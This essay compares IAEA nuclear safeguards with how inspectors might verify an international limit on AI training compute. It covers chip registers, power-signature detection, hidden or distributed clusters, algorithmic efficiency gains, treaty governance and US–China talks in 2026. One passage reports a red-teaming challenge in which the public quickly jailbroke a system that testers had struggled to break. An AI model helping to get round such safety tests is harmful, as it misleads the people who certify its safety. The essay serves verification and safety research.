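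Even if the Secretariat had already drawn the broader conclusion for Iran, it would have had no basis for renewing it for 2021, because Iran stopped applying the Protocol that February and the conclusion depends on the access the Protocol provides. Earlier findings would have remained valid for the years they covered. Similarly, inspectors verified nearly all of the 60 per cent enriched uranium before the attacks, but those measurements cannot show where the uranium is today.

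The attacks have also made Iran warier of telling inspectors where things are. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings on Iran twice in 18 months, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover. The timing does not show that the reports caused the attacks, but a government that expects more bombing will hesitate to disclose the location of a surviving plant, and the broader conclusion requires it to disclose much more. In November 2026, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, Iran asked the IAEA about confidentiality, and the IAEA promised to protect the information it held.

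Iran has since lost the early-relief clause as well. The clause would have eased UN sanctions once the IAEA drew the broader conclusion, but it ceased to apply when the old sanctions returned in September 2025. Iran would still have to restore the Protocol before the IAEA could give credible assurance about undeclared material. Even if the IAEA then drew the conclusion, no UN sanction would end automatically. The Security Council would have to decide to lift the sanctions, and any permanent member could veto the decision, as in the case of Iraq.

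## What would inspectors have to rule out under an AI agreement?

Suppose governments agreed that nobody may train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations. Training creates a model by running calculations on huge amounts of data, and the largest training runs use many thousands of specialised chips for months. To reach a finding like the broader conclusion, inspectors would have to check the declared data centres and satisfy themselves that nobody was training a model above the limit anywhere else in the country.

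No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted several. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text that puts the United States and China in charge. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people until someone can make it safe.

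Nuclear history gives some reason to think inspectors could verify an AI agreement. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) looked at agreements on non-proliferation, on the American and Soviet arsenals, and on nuclear tests. He found no known major failure of the strongest inspection system in any of the three groups. The failures came under earlier, weaker systems, above all the IAEA's old safeguards, which focused on declared sites. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same gap. Baker thought AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if engineers first found ways to inspect chips without exposing trade secrets.

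### What could take the place of nuclear material?

The IAEA counts uranium and plutonium because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without one of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, proposes that inspectors of an AI agreement count compute, the amount of calculation that AI chips do. The paper rejects electricity, which has too many other uses, and algorithms and data, which take up very little space.

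| Nuclear safeguards | Possible AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Specialised AI chips | The same chips can do permitted or forbidden work |
| Significant quantity | Number of operations in a forbidden run | Better algorithms reduce the number needed for a dangerous model |
| Initial inventory | Register of AI chips | Companies sold millions of chips before any register existed |
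| Declarations | Lists of data centres, chips and large training runs | Training code and data are much more secret than a fuel inventory |
| Access | Visits to data centres and suspected sites | Inspectors cannot see what a chip is calculating |
| Environmental samples | None | A training run leaves no particles behind |
| Acquisition path | Steps towards a forbidden run | New research can shorten a path within months |

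Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Each chip can carry a serial number, so inspectors don't have to estimate quantities, as they do with uranium powder stuck in pipes. The supply chain is also very narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of those chips.

Besides counting chips and checking their location, inspectors have to account for how the chips are used over time. Plutonium that is still sealed in its store has not been put in a bomb, but a chip can stay in its declared rack all year and still be used in a forbidden run.

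AI inspectors would also be more likely than nuclear inspectors to arrive too late. Enriched uranium particles can remain on a wall for years, but an operator can delete the records of a training run and return the chips to ordinary work. Someone can also copy the finished model's files and take them elsewhere. If inspectors discovered the run a month later, they could seize the chips but might not know whether they had found every copy of the model.

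### How many chips would a forbidden run need?

The number of chips depends on how fast each one works and how long the government is willing to wait:

chips = total operations / (operations per second per chip × seconds)

A typical AI chip of the early 2020s, such as Nvidia's H100, might manage 4×10^14 useful operations per second during training. A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) would therefore need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts (MW). Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so the chips alone would cost about $1 billion.

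What inspectors would have to rule out depends heavily on the legal limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four of them set an absolute limit on training, ranging from 10^24 operations in the MIRI draft to 10^27.

| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
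| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW |

A government could complete the 10^26 run in a year with only about 7,900 chips and 11 MW, or in 29 days with 100,000 chips. To stop the faster run, inspectors would have to check at least once a month, as the IAEA aims to do with separated plutonium.

Newer chips also reduce the number of chips and the power needed. If a chip did four times as much work as an H100 on twice the power, the 90-day run would need about 8,000 chips and 22 MW. Researchers therefore usually count in "H100-equivalents", which measure a chip by the work it can do.

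A government planning such a run could misuse a declared data centre, divert or smuggle chips, build a hidden cluster, spread the work over many small sites, or find an algorithm that needs less compute. Baker and colleagues point out that it would choose the route inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of noticing misuse of a declared site but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, their chance of catching a government that knew these odds would be about 20 per cent.

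### Misusing a declared data centre

Most agreements would let companies keep running finished models for customers (inference). An operator with 100,000 chips could pretend to use all of them for inference while 32,000 carried out a forbidden run. Spread over a year, the run would need only 8 per cent of the site's chip time. Inspectors whose estimate of chip use could be wrong by 10 per cent might not notice.

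Measuring power use is one way to tell training from other work. In most large training runs, the chips work in step and pause together to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls in a pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Their method withstood many, but not all, attempts at disguise.

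Even with an error rate of 3 per cent, inspectors at a large site would have 300 false alarms to investigate if they took one reading from each of 10,000 chips doing permitted work. Repeating the readings would help with random errors, but an unusual program might produce the same wrong reading every time.

Inspectors would also rarely get so close to the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* therefore examines a meter that measures the whole facility from outside the operator's control. It mainly finds that such a meter can detect training in which the chips work in step, and that hiding the pattern is expensive. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a model of a data centre and its meter. A trial at a working site, with engineers paid to deceive the inspectors, would be more convincing.

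Even a perfect meter would only show that training was happening. If the agreement allowed smaller training runs, inspectors would have to check that each run was what the operator claimed. They could re-run randomly chosen parts of the declared work on their own chips and compare the results. If 10 per cent of the declared work was fake and a re-run always exposed a fake, thirty random checks would catch at least one fake about 96 per cent of the time. In practice, an operator might be able to forge records that passed. Both sides would also have to trust that the inspectors' computers would not leak the developer's code and data.

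Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a cruder measure is especially promising. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128 and restrict the data flowing in and out of each group. A group could still answer customers' questions, which requires little data transfer, but it could not efficiently share a large training run with other groups. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing any code, though inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had added a faster connection.

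The most complete record of a chip's work would come from security features inside the chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that current features could resist a government, because researchers have repeatedly broken them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module. If inspectors could not trust existing chips, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

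In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could get around both on-chip features and external sensors until engineers made substantial progress. The power studies of 2026 are a step toward that. For now, the most dependable option is probably to keep inspectors in the building and switch off any chips whose work the operator cannot explain.

### Diverted and smuggled chips

Inspectors would need to know how many chips a country had before they could detect a missing one. The MIRI draft gives each government 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Each government would then update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Otherwise an operator could report that 5 per cent of its chips had burned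 out and send them to a secret site.

Inspectors could test the register much as the IAEA tested South Africa's uranium accounts, by comparing it with past production:

chips made = chips registered + chips destroyed + chips in small exempt clusters + chips missing

The research organisation Epoch AI has tried something similar using public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Many of the 4.5 million chips it did not trace to an owner probably belong to ordinary companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a closer search.

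That is a good result for researchers without access to company records, but inspectors would need to do far better. A run of 10^26 operations needs 32,000 chips, or 0.16 per cent of the world's 20.2 million. Even if inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of those chips, the rest could carry out six such runs at once.

Smuggling makes the starting inventory even harder to establish. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, despite American export controls. Even 100,000 is three times as many as the example requires. The buyers had good reason to keep these chips out of sales records, and a government that had tolerated the trade might not want to reveal how many it had.

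New chips should be easier to track, because so few factories can make them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and check that it reached a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that this could work with today's supply chain and that, in the worst case, governments could stop production. If every new chip were accounted for, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only when the agreement began. But Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility, not whether companies or governments would accept the controls.

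Some researchers would like chips to report their own location. A chip could exchange messages with servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret digital key could fake the replies from somewhere else. As a low-tech alternative, they suggest that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leaves. The IAEA already does much the same with spent fuel.

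### Could a government hide 32,000 chips?

A 45 MW data centre is hard to disguise because it has to get rid of so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten write that even a 10 MW facility, enough for about 10,000 H100s, needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which an analyst might see from above. The building itself may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them would look odd.

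This clue becomes weaker below about 10 MW. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A data centre with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioners.

Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten discuss, showed the same pattern. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and more work might improve the result. The test also did not show how well the classifier would detect a large site that a government was trying to hide.

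Electricity records have a similar limit. A 2023 estimate, which was probably too low, put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. Visiting all of them would be about as big a job as the IAEA already has. The same estimate gave 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. Inspectors would also have to consider other heavy users of electricity, such as cryptocurrency mines. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned it into a data centre.

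Inspectors can immediately recognise a large data centre from the racks, cables and cooling equipment inside. The difficulty, as with a hidden nuclear laboratory, is knowing which building to inspect.

A determined government could make that harder by generating its own power or building underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme case, a secret seabed site with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s. Such a site seems technically possible, but large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult under water. Inspectors would also have a good chance of noticing its construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. A mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building easier still, since trucks and workers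 could come and go without attracting attention.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not fully rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The 32,000 chips in the example fall within that range. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden clusters than the public research suggests, but other governments would have to trust the agencies' claims.

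### Spreading the run over many sites

A government could connect several small data centres instead of hiding one large one. Seven sites with about 4,600 chips each would use 6.4 MW apiece, making them too small for satellites to pick out reliably. Exchanging results between distant sites slows training, so the government would probably need more chips in total. Scher and Thiergart still regard distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification, which is why they would rather track chips than look for data centres.

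Spreading out also has a drawback for a cheating government, because each site needs its own chips, electricity and staff. Suppose inspectors had a 5 per cent chance of finding any one small site, and these chances were independent. They would find at least one of seven sites 30 per cent of the time. If the government used 33 sites of about 1,000 chips each, they would find at least one 82 per cent of the time. This calculation is weak because it assumes that smaller sites are no harder to find. If the chance fell to 1 per cent for each of the 33 sites, inspectors would find at least one only 28 per cent of the time.

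The MIRI draft addresses this by setting its limit for undeclared clusters at 16 H100s. According to Scher and colleagues, a run of 10^24 operations would take about two years on 16 chips, so a violator would have to connect many such clusters to finish sooner. But inspectors have no good way to find 16 chips in an office basement. They would depend on sales records, informants and investigations of the black market. Scher and colleagues expect that registering the clusters near this limit would take until the second year.

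### Would someone talk?

Whatever method a government used to cheat, some people would have to know about it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

Insiders and exiles have revealed secret weapons programmes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which broke a treaty that had no inspectors. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group disclosed nuclear work that Iran had kept secret. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need little new technology, so governments could start using them at once.

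Nobody knows how often they would succeed, because programmes that stayed secret are not in the historical record. A government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could take over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could report a violation.

### What happens when algorithms improve?

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is today, but the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling because researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that it falls about threefold each year. The table applies this rate to the example and keeps the chips and the 90-day deadline the same.

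| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0×10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |
| 4 | 1.2×10^24 | 400 | 0.6 MW |
| 5 | 4.1×10^23 | 130 | 0.2 MW |

Within two years, the cluster would be too small for satellites to identify reliably. After five, it would fit in a couple of shipping containers. Inspectors would also have to account for chips much more precisely. The number of missing chips needed for a forbidden run would fall from 32,000 at the start to 1,200 after three years, or about one in every 17,000 of the chips that Epoch AI counted.

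The threefold rate is an average of past progress and may not hold for the next few years. The number of chips would take five years to fall to about 1,000 if the compute needed only halved each year, but just over two years if it fell fivefold each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to a study that Scher and colleagues cite.

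A fixed legal limit would not solve this problem. After three years, a developer could use 3.7×10^24 operations, far below the limit of 10^26, to train a model as capable as the one the agreement was meant to prevent, and inspectors could still truthfully report that everyone had complied. To keep preventing such models, governments would have to lower the limit about threefold every year, and inspectors would have to search for ever smaller clusters.

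Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict the research. Their draft bans work on more efficient training methods and limits larger permitted runs to techniques on an approved list. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so inspectors could interview many of them. The Additional Protocol is a partial precedent because it requires states to declare fuel-cycle research. But centrifuge research needs workshops and specialised parts, while a few programmers could test some new training methods on a small number of chips, and inspectors have no proven way to detect that.

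A government could also save compute by starting with a model that someone else had trained, much as a bomb-maker could save work by buying enriched uranium. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download some of them. The MIRI draft limits further training of such models to 10^23 operations. A run of that size would take only 32 chips for 90 days, and they would use about half as much power as a few dozen electric kettles.

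Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given level of AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to monitor the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences before others can build similar ones. MIRI's researchers want a halt that could last for decades, which would work only if inspectors could limit progress in algorithms as well as count chips.

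## Could such a finding decide when AI restrictions are eased?

A state that earns the broader conclusion gets fewer inspections, but it is still barred from building a nuclear weapon. Under most proposals for limiting AI, however, governments would at some point raise or abolish the limit itself, and companies could then lawfully train the models that the agreement had banned. Inspectors could help with that decision by finding that nobody had cheated, but governments could not learn from this finding whether the more capable models were safe.

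A mistaken finding would also do more harm under an AI agreement than under IAEA safeguards. If the IAEA wrongly draws the broader conclusion about a state, inspectors check its spent fuel less often than they should, but they can return to the old schedule once they discover the error. Someone may have trained a dangerous model before governments notice that they were wrong to lift a limit on AI.

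### Compliance and safety are separate questions

Suppose the United States and China limit training runs to 10^26 operations for five years, and inspectors find no sign of a larger run. Each government can then be fairly confident that its rival will not start the next phase with a secret lead. But the inspectors will have learned nothing about how a model trained with 10^27 operations would behave, because if everyone complied, no such model exists to test.

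The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues suggests several conditions for lifting its halt, but a finding that everyone had complied is not among them. One condition is a strong record in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

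Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set out criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Finke then graded possible conditions for raising an AI limit, again without including compliance. The table gives his grades for four of these conditions and a main weakness of each.

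| Condition for raising the limit | Does it track the real risk? | Can governments verify it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Developers can prepare for the day the limit ends |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Safe behaviour by permitted models is weak evidence about larger ones |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Governments may never agree to create it |
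| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Experts disagree about what is enough |

The last condition comes closest to what governments need to know, and it is the hardest to define. Finke describes one attempt to measure safety, in which testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful content. After 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases, though many had succeeded on some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. Officials relying on the first round would have thought the system much safer than it was.

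The value of the broader conclusion also depends on how well inspectors searched. But it addresses a factual question, whether a state has undeclared nuclear material. Deciding whether a future AI model is safe enough requires both a forecast and a judgement about how much risk to accept. An agreement should therefore require a safety assessment as well as a compliance finding before governments raise the limit.

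### Does the comparison with the IAEA hold?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent to nuclear material. Unless someone solves this problem, an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution without the knowledge that makes its findings credible. Earlier critics had objected that AI, unlike uranium, is intangible software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that this may be true of a trained model, but developing one takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy.

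Both points are right, but one applies to a finding about compliance and the other to a finding about safety. Inspectors can count chips, so they can gather evidence about compliance much as the IAEA does. The nuclear method doesn't help with the safety assessment, because a model's abilities can't be counted in the same way. For that assessment, the 2025 paper relies on independent tests of whether a model would, for example, help someone make a biological weapon.

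Other critics point to the IAEA's past difficulties with enforcement, a common criticism according to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The review suggests that AI governance may instead develop as a patchwork of overlapping institutions. These institutions could share test results and set standards, but they would be a poor basis for lifting a limit, because two of them might reach opposite findings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still describes the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, with their inspectorates, as the strongest precedents for binding limits on AI.

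### Who would decide?

Russia and others objected to the IAEA Secretariat's discretion even though it mainly affected how often inspectors visited a reactor. Governments and companies would put far more pressure on officials who could allow or forbid the next generation of AI models.

Scher and colleagues would leave the final decision to governments. In their draft, a technical body proposes changes to the limits, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can veto these changes. The head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

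Since each Council member has a veto, either could keep the limit in place indefinitely, as any permanent member of the Security Council could with the sanctions on Iraq. A veto can also stop governments from tightening a rule that new technology has made outdated. Wasil and colleagues cite the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls by consensus and in which Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists.

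The draft also requires consensus for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. The draft partly compensates for this by having each country run its own verification effort and giving both all the information the technical body receives.

A council of independent experts could avoid the vetoes, but Finke expects governments to resist handing the decision to people who may weigh the risks differently. He suggests that a new organisation propose the conditions for easing the limit and that governments accept or reject them.

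The most workable arrangement is probably for technical staff to decide whether everyone complied, as they do at the IAEA, and for governments to decide whether to raise the limit. Governments would then be accountable for the risk they accepted, but they could not change the staff's findings to justify it.

### What should the finding unlock?

The closest equivalent to integrated safeguards would be fewer checks at declared data centres, but the nuclear argument for lighter inspection doesn't apply there. A government that diverted spent fuel would still need a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, while an operator with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in its declared building within a month. In this respect, a large cluster of chips is more like separated plutonium, which the IAEA still aims to check every month.

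Some checks could still become lighter. Once inspectors had accounted for nearly all of a country's chips, they could make fewer visits to aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity. They could also spend less time at data centres where engineers had divided the chips into groups too isolated from one another to work together on a large training run.

Governments could raise the limit in small steps, as Finke suggests. After each step, researchers could study the new models before anyone trained larger ones. Scher and colleagues would also allow the technical body to approve supervised runs above the limit for particular uses, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

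Easing a compute limit could have a larger effect than the size of the step suggests. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, after two years developers could use 10^26 operations to train a model that would once have taken 9×10^26. If governments then raised the limit tenfold, the combined effect would be the same as a 90-fold increase with the original methods. Governments could slow these efficiency gains by restricting research into better training methods, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how they might check compliance.

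In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend a path to full release called Plan A, which they do not offer as a prediction. Under the plan, as summarised in ITmedia's Japanese article *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. From 2035 to 2039 they keep AI at the level of top human experts while researchers develop reliable ways to train honest systems and verify that they are safe. Governments ease the rules from 2040, once they have confirmed safety, and AI systems help to check their successors.

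The people making such a finding would have a much harder task than the IAEA has in drawing the broader conclusion. They would be certifying a technology more capable than themselves, partly on the advice of other AI systems. Semafor's *View* also compares the plan's picture of world leaders setting aside their interests to a fairy tale.

### Could a fixed date replace the finding?

An expiry date is easy to verify, and governments are used to treaties that have one. The 1991 START treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, for example, had a term of 15 years. But an AI limit with a fixed expiry date would end even if the risk were still high. Developers who expected it to expire could spend the final year buying chips and preparing data, then start their largest training runs the day after it ended.

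The fixed date for Transition Day removed much of Iran's incentive to earn the conclusion. Finke's recommendation could create a similar problem. He recommends that the agreement end after five years and that the new organisation propose conditions for easing the limit before then. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A government that wanted the limit gone could reject every proposal and refuse an extension.

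Under the opposite rule, the limit would stay until everyone agreed to lift it, so any government could block its removal indefinitely. A compromise would be to make the date a deadline for governments to vote on a safety assessment. If they could not agree, the limit would continue for one more year, perhaps up to three times. If a country kept inspectors out, the date would be postponed by the same length of time.

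### Renewing and withdrawing the finding

The IAEA usually publishes each year's conclusion around the middle of the following year, so nuclear material diverted in January might not affect a published conclusion for about 17 months. The IAEA can alert its Board sooner. A forbidden AI training run might take one month. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have governments update their chip registers at least every 90 days, and inspectors could renew a compliance finding on the same schedule.

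If inspectors lost access to a country's data centres, governments could cancel the next increase in the limit and restore full inspection, but they could not undo any training already completed. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model could cause catastrophic harm merely by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running such a model.

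Withdrawing the finding would therefore be much less effective after a restart than before one. Governments could preserve some control by requiring developers to keep each new model in monitored data centres until the next review. This would not work if the developer had published the model's files or someone had stolen them.

Inspectors can also lose access through no fault of the government, as happened in Ukraine. An AI agreement could freeze the limit in such cases until inspectors returned, and reserve sanctions for violations. Otherwise, a hostile state could bring sanctions on a rival by attacking or occupying its data centres.

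A government might instead leave the agreement. Finke would allow this in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that begins building a rival data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that states can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limited consequences, as North Korea did in 2003.

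### Would the finding come too late?

If AI inspectors took four years to reach a first conclusion, roughly as long as the IAEA took in Japan, the number of chips needed for the forbidden run in the earlier example would fall from 32,000 to about 400 in that time. The inspectors might have ruled out a hidden cluster of 32,000 chips, but not one of about 400, which would by then be enough for the run.

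AI inspectors could probably work faster than this comparison suggests. Many of the longest waits for the IAEA's broader conclusion were in countries with little to inspect, whereas an AI inspectorate could start with the few countries that hold most of the chips and send most of its inspectors there.

Governments could also start building a verification system before they agree on any limit. Baker notes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. He suggests building an incomplete system for AI, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly when leaders want to. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes a similar argument, noting that the IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. However, those safeguards then took decades to develop. Even under the MIRI draft, registering the smallest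 clusters would continue into the second year, so a credible finding for a whole country is unlikely before then.

A country that cheats could also catch up quickly. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause involving a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In the main example, computing power doubles every six months. The follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret if it began at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later.

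The leading country has to discover the cheating and respond within that time. As the time shrinks, deterring a violation requires more monitoring. After 18.9 months in Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than at least one of the countries gains from the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, still short of the five years in Plan A.

These exact figures mean little because Gan had to assume how much each government would gain and lose. The general point is more convincing. If a cheater could catch up in six months, an annual finding might come after the pause had failed. Governments could gain time by limiting the growth of computing power as well as the size of training runs, but that would leave less computing power for ordinary AI services.

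### The leading AI powers are nuclear-weapon states

Nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer the IAEA for inspection, and they never receive the broader conclusion. The United States and China would therefore have to accept far more scrutiny under an AI agreement than they accept from the IAEA. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* warns that countries with a Security Council veto can also protect themselves and their allies from sanctions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* criticises the inequality of a system in which five powers keep nuclear weapons but forbid them to others.

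An AI agreement could avoid part of this inequality by setting the same limit for everyone. Inspectors could then conclude that all American AI chips had stayed within the limit, whereas they could not truthfully conclude that all American nuclear material is in peaceful use. Other countries might still object to a Council run by the United States and China.

The START treaties may be a better guide than the IAEA to how two rival powers would verify each other. The United States and Russia inspected each other and handled disputes in a joint commission, without an international body certifying either of them. Wasil and colleagues also describe how this failed. Russia stopped on-site inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START, the last of these treaties, in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would keep to the treaty's limits,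 but neither could check the other as well as before.

Hibbs (2024), in *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, suggests that if nuclear-armed states gave up their weapons, inspectors' main task might be to detect any attempt to rebuild them. Hibbs expects this to be harder in some respects than ordinary safeguards. Inspectors of an AI pause would face the same problem from the first day, because both powers would still have the engineers, chips and data centres for a forbidden training run.

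### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No international agreement limits how large an AI model anyone may train, so inspectors have no compliance to certify. The United States and China have mostly discussed how to warn each other about accidents.

Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that China tends to see American proposals for limits as a trap. But in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

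Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Their governments also established a regular dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the summit's results might already be close to the most that relations allow.

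Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

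Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Inspectors would struggle to check such a promise because it concerns how commanders use software. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader understanding on AI safety but mentions no limit on training. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved and that the leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

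The two governments also differ over who should be in charge. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A central UN role would be hard to combine with a two-member Executive Council.

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary arrangement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could report that a company's controls were weak, but the accord gives no one the legal power to stop a training run.

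Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow AI development. He and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, according to the news agency ANI. Employees of AI companies have also asked governments to "pace" development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of doing so would outweigh the harm. They recommend preparing anyway, by setting thresholds at which automated AI research would become too risky and by developing verification technology that rival governments could trust.

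An inspectorate is further off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a proposal for the United States and China to negotiate an International Artificial Intelligence Agency by 2028. If its inspectors started that year and took as long as the IAEA did in Japan, they would reach their first conclusion in 2032 or 2033.
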